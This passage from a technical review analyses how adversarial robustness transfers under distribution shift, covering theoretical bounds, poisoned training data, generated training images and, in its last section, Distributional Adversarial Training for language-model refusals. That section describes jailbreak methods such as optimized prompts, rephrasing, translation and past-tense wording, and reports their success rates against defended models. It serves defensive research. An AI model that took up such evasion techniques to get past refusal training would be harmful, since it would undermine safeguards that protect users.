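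With these definitions, the robust risk for perturbations of size ε equals the highest risk of any distribution in an order-∞ ball of radius ε. A distribution in the ball moves each example by at most ε, so no example's loss can exceed its robust loss. Moving every example to its worst point within ε makes each loss equal its robust loss.

An order-1 ball of the same radius is larger, since a few examples can move far if the rest stay still. Suppose a model correctly classifies ten equally likely inputs. Two of them are 0.3 from the decision boundary and eight are 4 away. If every input can move by at most 0.1, the robust error is 0. If only the average movement is limited to 0.1, moving the two nearest inputs across the boundary uses 0.06, and the remaining 0.04 can move 1% of the total probability across from the distant inputs. The worst-case error is therefore 21%.

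Adversarial training can protect against a natural shift if every deployment input lies within ε of a training counterpart with the same label. The ordinary risk on Q is then at most R^rob_P, even if the total variation distance between P and Q is 1. For example, the condition holds with ε = 0.01 if the thermometer used in deployment reads 0.01 degrees too high. A change from photographs to cartoons alters pixel values by far more than experiments typically allow, which is only a few 255ths of the pixel range.

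When the loss is smooth and ε is small, Mehrabi and colleagues' general formula gives

R^rob_P ≈ R_P + ε × average size of the loss gradient

where the gradient measures how fast the loss changes with the input. Adversarial training therefore acts roughly like a penalty on models whose loss is sensitive to small changes in their inputs.

### The cost on benign data

The adversary may leave an input unchanged, so a model's benign risk never exceeds its robust risk on the same distribution. But the model with the lowest robust risk can have a higher benign risk than the ERM model.

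Suppose x is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and y is x plus noise that is also 1 or −1 with equal probability. The model predicts θx, and the loss is the squared error. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, give the robust loss of a linear model, which in this case is

(|y − θx| + ε|θ|)²

ERM gives θ = 1, which has a benign risk of 1 and, with ε = 0.5, a robust risk of 2.25. Adversarial training gives θ = 0.4, which lowers the robust risk to 1.8 but raises the benign risk to 1.36. The smaller weight reduces the attacker's influence on the prediction but makes the prediction too small on average. Without noise, θ = 1 would minimize both risks.

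Mehrabi and colleagues study this trade-off with unlimited training data, so collecting more data can't remove it. Their attacker can choose any distribution within an order-2 Wasserstein ball, which limits the root mean square movement of the inputs. For linear regression, the worst risk over this ball is

(√R_P + ε × length of the weight vector)²

In the example, this quantity has its minimum, 1.87, at θ = 0.42, where the benign risk is 1.33. Minimizing weighted sums of the two risks gives the compromises between this model and the ERM solution. In their calculations, the range of compromises widened as the attacker became stronger.

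For classification, whether there is a trade-off between standard and adversarial risk depends on how perturbation size is measured. Mehrabi and colleagues consider two classes of normally distributed inputs with opposite means. If the features are independent with equal spread, and perturbation size is Euclidean length, the same linear classifier minimizes both risks. This is easiest to see when each input can move by at most ε. The attack then moves every input up to ε closer to the boundary for any linear classifier, so it doesn't change how the classifiers rank.

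An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε has more influence on classifiers that use many weak features. Suppose all features have a standard deviation of 1, and one has class means of ±1 while 100 others have class means of ±0.1. The best ordinary classifier uses all 101 features and has a benign error of 7.9%. With ε = 0.2, its error rises to 55.6%, because the attack reverses the sign of each weak feature's mean. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a robust error of 21.2%, but its benign error is 15.9%, about twice that of the ordinary classifier.

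Mehrabi and colleagues trace the trade-off between the two risks in classification by minimizing weighted sums of them, as in regression. They justify this by claiming that 0-1 loss is convex in the model's weights. That claim is false, so their curves may miss some of the best trade-offs. They also fitted two-layer networks with random first layers to a quadratic function of ten inputs. Widening the networks from 250 to 1,000 units reduced both risks but not the trade-off between them. These results rely on the small-ε approximation.

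### Why robustness can transfer worse than accuracy

The same total variation bound applies to changes in ordinary and robust risk, but the actual changes can be very different. An ordinary prediction is correct if the input is on the right side of the decision boundary, but a robust one also requires the input to be too far from the boundary for an attacker to move it across. Suppose a rule flags readings of at least 0.5, and an attacker can change each reading by up to 0.3. If the training readings are 0 and 1, the rule makes no errors, with or without an attack. If the deployment readings are 0.3 and 0.7, with the same labels, the rule still makes no errors without an attack, but its robust error is 100%. A shift away from the boundary would make the rule more robust.

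Deng, Mahdavi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness of Robustness Transfer*, extend the class-based bound to robust risk:

R^rob_Q(h) ≤ R^rob_P(h) + d_rob(P, Q) + λ + complexity + sampling error

For each pair of models in the class, an attacker perturbs each input to maximize the disagreement between the two. The distance d_rob is the largest difference between P and Q in this attacked disagreement, over all pairs. The term λ is large if the best models for P and Q have high robust risk or disagree with each other. The complexity terms measure how closely the disagreements between pairs of models can match random signs on the training and deployment samples. The closer the match can be, the less reliable a distance estimated from those samples is.

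Deng and colleagues attribute the difficulty of transferring robustness to these complexity terms. They state in the abstract that, for linear models, the terms are always greater with an attack than without one, but their theorem shows only that they are at least as large, and only when the limit on the weights uses a p-norm with p between 1 and 2. For larger p, the theorem's lower bound on the complexity with an attack is below the complexity without one, so it doesn't establish which is larger.

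Even where it holds, the theorem is only a partial explanation. The complexity terms shrink as the samples grow, so they can't explain a loss of robustness that remains with unlimited data. In the example with readings of 0.3 and 0.7, the bound can account for the lost robustness only through d_rob and λ. A larger upper bound also doesn't prove that the actual loss is larger. The linear regression results use squared error, which doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality that the bound requires.

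The theory suggests limiting the sum of the absolute weights as a remedy. Under this limit, the extra complexity that the attack adds to the upper bound grows most slowly with the number of features. Deng and colleagues tested a penalty on this sum with a linear digit classifier, and it reduced the drop in robust accuracy on new datasets. However, a penalty can also reduce the drop by lowering accuracy on the original dataset.

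They also trained convolutional networks on each of five sets of digit images and tested them on the other four. Each set had 7,438 images, and the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. The network adversarially trained on MNIST, a set of plain handwritten digits, lost an average of 59 points of ordinary accuracy and 73 points of robust accuracy on the other sets. In 13 of the 20 pairs of training and test sets, adversarially trained networks lost more robust accuracy than ordinary accuracy. Robust accuracy rose in four pairs. For example, a network trained on photographs of house numbers had 42.6% robust accuracy on those photographs and 46.6% on MNIST.

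Adversarial training gave higher robust accuracy on the new set than ordinary training in all 20 pairs. It increased benign accuracy in only 10 pairs, and the average gain of 0.6 points came mostly from networks trained on MNIST.

Deng and colleagues explain the gains in benign accuracy with another bound. If P and Q have the same labelling rule, the benign error on Q is at most the robust error on P plus a remainder that shrinks as ε grows. But the robust error grows with ε. If the attacker can change every prediction, the remainder is close to 0 and the robust error is 100%, so the bound doesn't limit the benign error on Q.

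### TAROT

Yang, Lee and Kim (2025), in *TAROT*, derive a bound that contains the ordinary risk on P instead of the robust risk. For error rates, it becomes

R^rob_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + d_h(P, Q) + λ

Here λ is the joint error from the class-based bound for ordinary risk. For any other model h', there is a share of deployment inputs on which an attack can make h differ from what h' predicts for the unperturbed input. The distance d_h is the largest value, over all h', of this share minus the share of training inputs on which h and h' differ without an attack.

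The proof follows the one for the class-based bound, with the attacked h in place of h on deployment inputs.

For the rule with readings of 0.3 and 0.7 in deployment, R_P and λ are both 0 and d_h is 1, so the bound equals the true robust error of 100%. The attack affects the bound only through d_h, which can be positive even when P and Q are identical. The practical advantage is that training doesn't require adversarial examples from P.

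A simpler bound in the paper supports pseudo-labelling, in which an ordinary model, the teacher, labels the deployment inputs and a new model is adversarially trained on them. The new model's robust error is at most the teacher's error plus the share of inputs on which an attack makes the new model's label differ from the teacher's. If these are 10% and 25%, the robust error is at most 35%. However, the teacher's error on Q is unknown without deployment labels, and its mistakes carry over to the new model.

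TAROT combines pseudo-labelling with ordinary training on labelled examples from P, and also trains the network's features to reduce an estimate of d_h. It starts from features that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Yang and colleagues compared TAROT with pseudo-labelling starting from the same features. The table gives both methods' accuracies on deployment data, averaged over all the domain pairs they tested. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

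| Benchmark | Attack size | Pseudo-labelling, benign | TAROT, benign | Pseudo-labelling, robust | TAROT, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 16/255 | 88.0% | 89.3% | 83.0% | 83.3% |
| OfficeHome | 16/255 | 66.0% | 68.3% | 44.4% | 46.8% |
| VisDA2017 | 8/255 | 66.7% | 67.1% | 37.8% | 37.8% |
| DomainNet | 4/255 | 28.6% | 35.7% | 19.6% | 22.2% |

TAROT improves robust accuracy by between 0 and 2.7 points. The comparison with SRoUDA, an earlier method, is less favourable to TAROT than the paper suggests. The paper gives SRoUDA's average robust accuracy on OfficeHome as 33.4%, but that is the result for one pair of domains. The twelve results in the table average 42.5%.

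Yang and colleagues describe TAROT's robustness as "essentially domain-invariant" because it also did well on domains other than the deployment domain. The largest gains were on the original training domain. For example, when they adapted a model from artworks to photographs, TAROT's robust accuracy on artworks was 64.2%, compared with 19.4% for pseudo-labelling, but only TAROT had trained on labelled artworks. On domains that neither method had used, TAROT's robust accuracy ranged from 1 point below pseudo-labelling's to 4 points above it, and was 1.6 points higher on average.

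Starting from adversarially trained features seems to matter more than which of the two methods is used. Without them, both methods did much worse, especially against larger attacks. This may be because the full bound contains a term proportional to ε times how steeply the model's scores change near deployment inputs, and adversarial training tends to reduce this steepness.

### Stability and poisoned training data

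These bounds start from a risk on P, but a developer observes only the robust loss on the training sample. The difference between the two is the robust generalization gap. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, bound its expected value through stability, the effect of replacing one training example. For a convex loss and one pass through the data with a constant step size, their bound is

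gap ≤ ηαLT + (2αLT/n) × (2.41σ + 2√(ηL)) + 4L√(αrT)/n

Here n is the number of training examples, T the number of training steps and α the step size. L is the maximum change in the loss per unit change in the model's parameters. η captures the effect of the attack and equals 2ε times the maximum change in the gradient used in training per unit change in the input.

The bound depends on the data distribution through σ, which measures how much the gradients vary between examples, and r, which is the robust risk at the start of training minus the lowest achievable robust risk. Earlier bounds for adversarial training did not contain such quantities, so they stayed the same when the data changed. The new bound also shows that starting from a model with a low robust risk can help.

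The bound can still be too large to be useful. Suppose L, σ and r are all 1, the step size is 0.01 and there are n = 10,000 examples. Without an attack, the bound is about 0.05. With ε = 8/255 and a gradient that changes by at most 1 per unit of input, it is about 6.3, which adds no constraint on a loss that already lies between 0 and 1. Nearly all of the 6.3 comes from the first term, which isn't divided by n.

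Wang and colleagues state that the bound for non-convex losses, which include those of neural networks, shrinks as n grows, but under their formula this is true only without an attack. If ε is fixed and positive, another factor grows with n and cancels the improvement.

In experiments, the gap grew with the size of the attack, and even an attack of 2/255 made it much larger than in ordinary training. On two image datasets, robust test accuracy rose for the first 100 passes through the training data and then declined, while the gap kept growing. A developer should therefore monitor robust accuracy on held-out data to decide when to stop training.

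Wang and colleagues also apply their bound to poisoned training data, where it limits the gap between the robust loss on the poisoned sample and the robust risk on the poisoned distribution. That risk may be very different from the robust risk on benign data. In experiments with one type of poisoning on images of 100 kinds of object, stronger poisoning narrowed the gap while robust test accuracy fell, so a small gap on poisoned data does not show that the model is robust.

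This kind of poisoning can change every training image slightly, so the earlier limit of 2η, where η was the share of altered examples, doesn't help. The size of the changes matters instead. If the attacker changes each pixel by at most 8/255 and leaves the labels alone, every benign image is within 8/255 of its poisoned version. A model's benign risk is therefore at most its robust risk on the poisoned distribution for attacks of 8/255. Limiting its robust risk on benign data for attacks of 4/255 would require measuring robustness on the poisoned data at 8/255 + 4/255 = 12/255. Wang and colleagues trained at only 4/255 against poisoning of 8/255, so a low robust training loss would not have given either guarantee.

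### Reliance on backgrounds

Natural shifts often break correlations that held in the training data. For example, cows usually appear on grass, so a classifier can learn to recognize the grass instead of the cow. Moayeri and colleagues call features like the grass spurious and features that determine the label core. They argue that adversarial training can make a model rely more on spurious features, because the attacker then has to divide the perturbation among more features.

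Suppose the label is 1 or −1, and in training both a core feature and a spurious feature equal the label. A linear model can predict perfectly by using only the core feature or by averaging the two. If the attacker can move the input by a Euclidean distance of 0.5, the robust squared loss is 0.25 for the core feature alone and 0.125 for the average. Adversarial training therefore produces the model that averages the two. If the spurious feature has the opposite sign in deployment, this model always predicts 0 and has a squared error of 1, while a model that uses only the core feature still has no error.

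If the attacker can instead change both features by 0.5 each, both models have a robust loss of 0.25, so adding the spurious feature doesn't lower the loss. But if the spurious feature is 3 or −3 in training instead of 1 or −1, the same perturbation has less effect on it. A model that uses only this feature has a robust loss of 0.028, so adversarial training gives the core feature no weight.

To test this on images, Moayeri and colleagues took 20 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet and evaluated them under two kinds of shift. The networks came in two sizes and were trained at five attack strengths, against attacks limited either in Euclidean length or in the change to each pixel. The first shift, ImageNet-C, adds corruptions such as noise and blur to the whole image, which leaves the link between object and background intact. The second, ObjectNet, shows household objects in people's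 homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

Adversarially trained networks were less accurate on ImageNet, so the comparison used the ratio of accuracy on the shifted images to accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio was about the same for all networks on ImageNet-C, but on ObjectNet it was lower for the adversarially trained ones. The ObjectNet result is only suggestive, because less accurate networks might lose a larger share of their accuracy on ObjectNet however they were trained. A better comparison would use ordinary networks with the same ImageNet accuracy as the adversarially trained ones. ObjectNet images also differ from ImageNet images in more than their backgrounds.

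Two other tests changed only the background. In ImageNet-9, the researchers compared accuracy on objects shown against backgrounds from the same class with accuracy on objects shown against random backgrounds. Nine of the ten networks trained against Euclidean attacks had a larger difference than ordinary networks, as did five of the ten trained against per-pixel attacks. For the larger network trained against the strongest Euclidean attack, random backgrounds reduced accuracy by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network.

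The second test used Waterbirds, in which 95% of training images show land birds on land or water birds on water. Moayeri and colleagues trained only a new final layer on these images. Switching the backgrounds reduced accuracy more for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones in all ten Euclidean cases and six of the ten per-pixel cases. The difference between the two attack types is consistent with the linear model, where a spurious feature helps against per-pixel attacks only if its scale is large enough.

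Relying on a spurious feature can help as long as its correlation with the label lasts. In one experiment, images had a slight colour tint that was correlated with the label, and networks trained on a stronger correlation were more accurate under attack on test images with the same correlation. Robust accuracy on held-out data from P can therefore improve because of a feature that will fail in deployment.

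### Robustness on unseen domains

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, measured how robustness carries over to a domain not used in training. They used four image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs and sketches. They trained a network on all but one domain, tested it on the remaining one without fine-tuning, and averaged the results over four runs. Adversarial training weighted the ordinary and robust losses equally, with perturbations of up to 2/255 per pixel. They too measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

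| Dataset | Ordinary training: benign accuracy, unseen domain | Adversarial training: benign accuracy, unseen domain | Adversarial training: robust accuracy, training domains | Adversarial training: robust accuracy, unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 80.2% | 75.3% | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| OfficeHome | 58.9% | 52.2% | 52.3% | 34.0% |
| VLCS | 74.6% | 69.2% | 58.8% | 47.1% |
| TerraIncognita | 44.1% | 27.5% | 52.9% | 4.0% |

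Networks with ordinary training had robust accuracies below 1% on every unseen domain, so adversarial training helped a great deal on the first three datasets. Much of the drop in robust accuracy on these datasets seems to reflect the drop in ordinary accuracy. On PACS, of the images that the adversarially trained network classified correctly without an attack, it also classified 82% correctly under attack in the training domains and 75% in the unseen domain. This share also fell by only 6 or 7 points on OfficeHome and VLCS.

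On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from cameras at different locations, the share fell from 74% to 14%. This dataset is a clear exception to Alhamoud and colleagues' conclusion that robustness generalizes to unseen domains. Robust accuracy was 52.9% in the training domains but only 4.0% in the unseen one.

Adversarial training also reduced benign accuracy on the unseen domain in all four datasets, by 5 to 17 percentage points. Alhamoud and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies in which adversarially trained networks did better on new tasks, and suggest that fine-tuning on the new data explains the difference. Deng and colleagues' digit networks sometimes improved without fine-tuning, although MNIST accounted for most of the gains.

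TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training, further raised robust accuracy in the training domains and also raised it in every unseen domain, from 56.7% to 58.0% on PACS and from 4.0% to 5.5% on TerraIncognita. Greater robustness in training therefore carried over, but it made little difference where the shift had already removed most of the protection. Alhamoud and colleagues also found that the visual similarity of two domains, measured by a distance between the distributions of their image features, poorly predicted how well robustness would transfer.

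## Adversarial training on generated data

A model needs far more training data to withstand attacks than to classify unaltered inputs well. CIFAR-10, the usual benchmark for robust image classifiers, has only 50,000 training images of ten kinds of object. A developer can train a generative model on these images and use it to produce millions more, but the generated images have a slightly different distribution from the real ones. Training on them therefore introduces a distribution shift, where P is now the distribution of generated examples and Q the distribution of real ones.

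Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, split the result of this exchange into three parts:

robustness on Q ≥ robustness on the training sample − generalization penalty − shift penalty

The generalization penalty is the difference in robustness between the training sample and P, and the shift penalty is the difference in robustness between P and Q. Generating more examples reduces only the generalization penalty.

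Suppose a model trained on 50,000 real images has robust accuracy 20 points lower on new images than on its training images, and this gap shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of training images. With 10 million generated images, the gap would be 1.4 points. If the model fits both training sets equally well, training on the generated images gives higher robust accuracy on new real images as long as the shift from generated to real images lowers robust accuracy by less than 18.6 points.

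The generator learned from the same 50,000 images, so its output contains no new observations of real objects. Any benefit has to come from the assumptions about images that are built into the generator's design.

### Average robustness and conditional Wasserstein distance

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that withstand every perturbation up to a fixed size. The theory of Sehwag and colleagues uses average robustness instead, which is the expected distance from an input to the nearest input that the model labels wrongly:

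Rob_Q(h) = average over (x, y) from Q of the smallest d(x, x′) with h(x′) ≠ y

If the model already misclassifies x, the distance is 0.

To compare P and Q, they take one label at a time, compute the Wasserstein distance between the generated and the real inputs with that label, and average the results over the labels. This average is the conditional Wasserstein distance, CW(P, Q). If the labels have the same proportions under P and Q, then for every model

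|Rob_Q(h) − Rob_P(h)| ≤ CW(P, Q)

For the proof, pair each real input x with a generated input x″ that has the same label y, so that the average distance between paired inputs is as small as possible. Let x′ be the nearest input to x″ that the model does not label y. By the triangle inequality,

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x″) + d(x″, x′)

The nearest wrongly labelled input to x is no further away than x′. Averaging over all pairs therefore gives Rob_Q(h) ≤ CW(P, Q) + Rob_P(h), and swapping P and Q gives the other direction.

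The pairing works only if the generated and real data have the same label proportions. Suppose that in both datasets harmful requests are 1 unit from the decision boundary and harmless ones are 3 units from it, so that CW(P, Q) is 0. If half of the generated requests and 1% of the real ones are harmful, average robustness is 2 on the generated data (P) and 2.98 on the real data (Q). This assumption of equal proportions roughly held in the main CIFAR-10 experiments, because the generated images were spread almost evenly over the ten classes.

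No smaller bound that depends only on CW holds for every model. Suppose each generated input is a real one moved 30% of the way towards the nearest input that the model labels wrongly. If the model's average robustness is 0.10 on real data, it is 0.07 on generated data, and the drop of 0.03 equals CW. This shift is tailored to one model, and Sehwag and colleagues leave open whether some training algorithm always does better than the bound.

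Average robustness is also an imperfect guide to robust accuracy. A model that classifies every input correctly, with each input 0.1 from the decision boundary, has an average robustness of 0.1. So does a model that misclassifies half of the inputs, which count as 0, and has the rest 0.2 from the boundary. With perturbations of up to 0.05, the first model has a robust error of 0% and the second has 50%.

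The same pairing does give a bound on robust error, provided that the developer leaves a margin δ. At most a share CW/δ of the pairs can be more than δ apart, so

robust error on Q at size ε ≤ robust error on P at size (ε + δ) + CW(P, Q)/δ

If the conditional Wasserstein distance (CW) between real and generated images is 0.001, and ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.02, then the error on real images under perturbations of up to ε is at most 5 percentage points higher than the error on generated images under perturbations of up to ε + δ = 0.05. A generator that is close to the real data therefore helps only if the model withstands larger perturbations on generated images than it needs to withstand on real ones.

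### The robust discriminator

Estimating CW from samples is hard. An ordinary domain classifier can't replace it, because the classifier can separate generated from real images almost perfectly whichever generator is used. Sehwag and colleagues tested seven generators. Even a four-layer network correctly identified the source of about 95% or more of the images, and ResNet-18, a larger network, identified at least 98.3%.

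The lowest of those figures is for DDPM, a diffusion model that generates images by removing noise step by step. It implies a total variation distance of about 0.97 or more from real images, so the total variation bound allows almost any change in robust risk. Yet a network adversarially trained on a million DDPM images alone had 53.1% robust accuracy on real test images, compared with 48.7% for one trained on the 50,000 real images. The differences the domain classifier detected evidently mattered little for recognizing objects.

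A robust discriminator is a domain classifier that has to stay correct when an attacker can perturb each image by up to ε. As ε grows, its accuracy falls towards 50%, and it falls sooner if the two distributions are close. Sehwag and colleagues train a discriminator at each of several perturbation sizes and use the area under the curve as a score, which they call ARC:

ARC = ∫ (best robust accuracy at ε − 1/2) dε

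If all real inputs are at 0 and all generated inputs are at 0.1, a threshold at 0.05 separates them perfectly until ε reaches 0.05. ARC is therefore 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, a quarter of the Wasserstein distance. With equal label proportions, ARC is never more than CW/4. This is because an attacker who can move every input by ε can move a real input and a generated one to their midpoint if they are at most 2ε apart, and no discriminator can tell them apart there.

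So a high score is evidence of a large distance, but a low score doesn't prove that the distance is small. The discriminator also doesn't use the labels, so swapping the cat and dog labels on perfect generated pictures would leave ARC at 0 but make CW large.

The table compares the generators. The robust accuracy figures are for a ResNet-18 trained on a million generated images and tested on real ones. FID (Fréchet inception distance), the standard measure of image quality, compares the features that a neural network extracts from generated and real images. Lower is better for both ARC and FID.

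| Generator | Robust accuracy on real images | ARC | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 53.1% | 0.06 | 3.17 |
| StyleGAN | 45.0% | 0.32 | 2.92 |
| WGAN-ALP | 43.5% | 1.09 | 12.96 |
| E2GAN | 39.6% | 1.19 | 11.26 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 33.7% | 1.30 | 4.30 |
| NDA | 33.4% | 1.43 | 12.61 |
| DiffBigGAN | 32.4% | 1.55 | 4.61 |

ARC ranks all seven generators in the right order, whereas FID ranks StyleGAN first. The perfect match is probably partly luck, since the last three generators are within 1.3 points of each other and all the results are for one dataset. The ARC ranking matched ordinary accuracy less closely, with StyleGAN second by ARC but fourth in accuracy.

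### Mixing real and generated images

In their main experiments, Sehwag and colleagues trained on both real and generated images, with a weight of 0.4 on the robust loss for real images and 0.6 on the loss for generated ones. With 10 million DDPM images, a large network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel rose from 53.1% to 60.6%, and its benign accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.0%. StyleGAN images lowered robust accuracy slightly, to 52.5%.

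The gains were smaller on other datasets: 3.4 points on CIFAR-100, 3.2 on a set of celebrity faces and 0.3 on a reduced-size ImageNet, for which the researchers had only 400,000 generated images to add to 1.2 million real ones. The researchers also used a robust discriminator to select the 10 million most realistic images from 15 million generated by a DDPM. This selection accounts for only 0.3 of the 7.5-point gain on CIFAR-10.

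Including real images also tightens the theoretical bound on the shift penalty, which falls to (1 − p) × CW when a share p of the training distribution is real. Sehwag and colleagues expect little benefit from this because real images are usually a small part of the total, but a weight of 0.4 makes them 40% of the training distribution, however few there are, and so lowers the bound by 40%.

Giving the real images extra weight reduces the effective sample size. By the rule of thumb for weighted examples, 50,000 real images with 40% of the weight and 10 million generated ones with 60% count as about 309,000 equally weighted images, which is still about six times the original training set.

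More data may also reduce the loss of benign accuracy that adversarial training normally causes. When the researchers trained a network to tell cars from trucks, this loss almost disappeared as they added more StyleGAN images. Mehrabi and colleagues showed that in some problems a trade-off between accuracy and robustness remains even with unlimited data, but here most of it seems to have come from a shortage of examples. With all ten classes, the loss shrank but did not disappear. Both experiments used a fairly weak attack.

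### Better generators and more images

Later work raised the CIFAR-10 figure mainly through better and more plentiful generated images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reached 66.1%, and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reached 70.7% with a newer diffusion model. The 2021 paper also found that adding unrealistic random images can improve robustness. Part of the benefit of extra data may therefore come from regularization, since closeness to the real distribution can't explain that result.

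Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how quality and quantity interact. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of seven different qualities, and fitted the test loss with the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and B and E depend on the images' FID. Larger networks and more images shrink the first two terms but not E, which is the floor. The estimated floor is 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for hypothetical images with an FID of 0. The difference of 0.08 corresponds roughly to the shift penalty, which more images from the same generator can't remove. A second version of the formula gives a difference of only 0.03.

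The estimate at an FID of 0 is an extrapolation, and it relies on FID, which failed to rank the seven generators in the table correctly. FID may work better here because all the images came from diffusion models or closely related models, some of which were deliberately run with too few steps to lower image quality.

Bartoldson and colleagues used their formulas to choose the sizes of a network and its training set, and the network reached 73.7% robust accuracy. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%. The researchers predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with perfect images and unlimited computation.

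The limit is partly due to the benchmark. Robust loss holds the label fixed, but a perturbation of 8/255 sometimes changes what a small image shows. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, examined the 2,629 attacked images that the team's best network got wrong. By the team's criteria, 727 of these no longer showed the labelled object clearly enough to count. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. If the three people would have correctly classified every image that the network got right, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. The study was small and the researchers were their own subjects, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

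Vision transformers have since done slightly better. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 75.0% robust accuracy in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They also varied the share of generated images in training. Against a weaker attack, robust accuracy was 56.9% with real images only, 73.8% with 90% generated images and 73.6% with generated images only. Real images therefore added almost nothing once generated ones were plentiful. The 56.9% figure exaggerates the gain from generated images, because Wu and colleagues did not stop training early and adversarial training on a small dataset overfits.

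*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The most robust model has 75.3% robust accuracy. Its benign accuracy is 93.6%, 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. The newest models reviewed date from 2024, so the comparison may miss later progress. Still, gains in robust accuracy have shrunk, from more than four points between the 2021 and 2023 results to about one and a half between the 73.7% network and the 75.3% model.

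### Distributional Adversarial Training

Adversarial training of language models usually aims to make the model refuse a harmful request however someone words it. Earlier methods start from a fixed set of harmful prompts and perturb their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model. Models trained this way often refuse prompts that an attacker has optimized against them, but comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense.

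Adversarial training can fail because the search misses the worst perturbation of a prompt, or because the training prompts don't cover the prompts that people write. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that existing methods fail because they address the first problem but neglect the second.

Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), generates the missing prompts. An ordinary language model continues a text from left to right, but a diffusion language model can fill in any missing part. Given a harmful response y, it can therefore produce prompts x that might have led to it. DAT then minimizes

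average over y and x of max over δ [log p(y | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ)] + λ × KL

The embedding perturbation δ makes the harmful response more likely and a refusal less likely, and training changes the model to do the opposite. The KL term, weighted by λ, penalizes changes in the model's answers to ordinary conversations.

For each of 100 harmful behaviours, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that drew the most harmful answers from the model they wanted to protect.

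### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem behind DAT applies the total variation bound for robust risk to one response at a time. Let ε now be the average, over real harmful responses, of the total variation distance between the real and the generated prompts for that response. If the robust loss lies between −M and M, then

|R^rob_Q − R^rob_P| ≤ 2Mε

The 2 appears because the loss has a range of 2M. For a loss between 0 and M the bound would be Mε.

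In the main text, Hu and colleagues define the risk on Q over all natural pairs of prompts and responses, but the proof covers only pairs with a harmful response. It therefore doesn't show how the model treats harmless requests, and the theorem is false when stated for all pairs. Suppose 1% of real pairs have a harmful response, and the robust loss is M on those and −M on all others. With a perfect generator, ε is 0 and the risk on P is M, but the risk over all real pairs is −0.98M.

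It also assumes that harmful responses occur with the same frequencies in training as in the real world, much as the Wasserstein bound assumes equal label proportions. In practice, the training responses come from a benchmark, so their frequencies may differ.

The paper reports no measurement of ε. As indirect evidence, it shows that the generated prompts are varied and often work on several models, but prompts with both properties can still be very unlike the ones people write. A domain classifier could give only a lower bound on ε, and the result for DDPM images suggests this bound might be close to 1.

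Filtering makes a small ε even less likely. If one generated prompt in 50 is effective enough to keep, the distribution of kept prompts is at a distance of at least 0.98 from the generator's distribution. Even if the generator matched real prompts perfectly, the bound would allow a difference of 1.96M out of a possible 2M.

Like cross-entropy, the training loss is unbounded unless the developer clips it, so it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions either. Hu and colleagues mention clipping as an option but don't report using it. They also removed the loss thresholds of an earlier method because the model became more robust without them.

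They also put practically no limit on the size of δ. An exact search could then turn any prompt into any other of the same length, so the robust loss would hardly depend on which prompts the generator produced. In practice the search takes only 20 or 40 steps, so the starting prompt still matters, but the theorem does not model this.

### Results on two language models

Hu and colleagues tested DAT on two small open models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, using five kinds of attack and 100 harmful behaviours from a different benchmark. They used an automated judge to assess whether each attack succeeded. The table shows the percentage of behaviours for which each kind of attack succeeded on Llama3-8B. MixAT is an earlier method that trains on both optimized prompts and embedding perturbations.

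| Training | Optimized text | Rewriting by another model | Random alterations | Repeated sampling | Generated prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 |
| Embedding perturbations only | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
| Generated prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |

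At least one attack succeeded on 36% of behaviours with DAT and on 77% with MixAT, the next best method. On Qwen2.5-14B the figures were 18% and 75%.

Nearly all of this advantage comes from the attack with generated prompts, which uses the same method that produced DAT's training prompts. On Llama3-8B, the other four attacks together succeeded on at most 10% of behaviours with MixAT and at least 8% with DAT, so DAT can be at most 2 points better against them. The test behaviours were different from the training behaviours, so DAT did learn something general about this kind of prompt. It is unclear whether DAT also protects better against the prompts people write, because none of the five attacks used a sample of them. The paper opens with translation and changes of tense as examples of the problem, but its main results don't include a separate test of either.

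The results support the distinction between the two sources of error. Training on generated prompts without perturbations left the model vulnerable to random alterations, and training on perturbed versions of a fixed set of prompts left it vulnerable to generated prompts. DAT greatly reduced both vulnerabilities.

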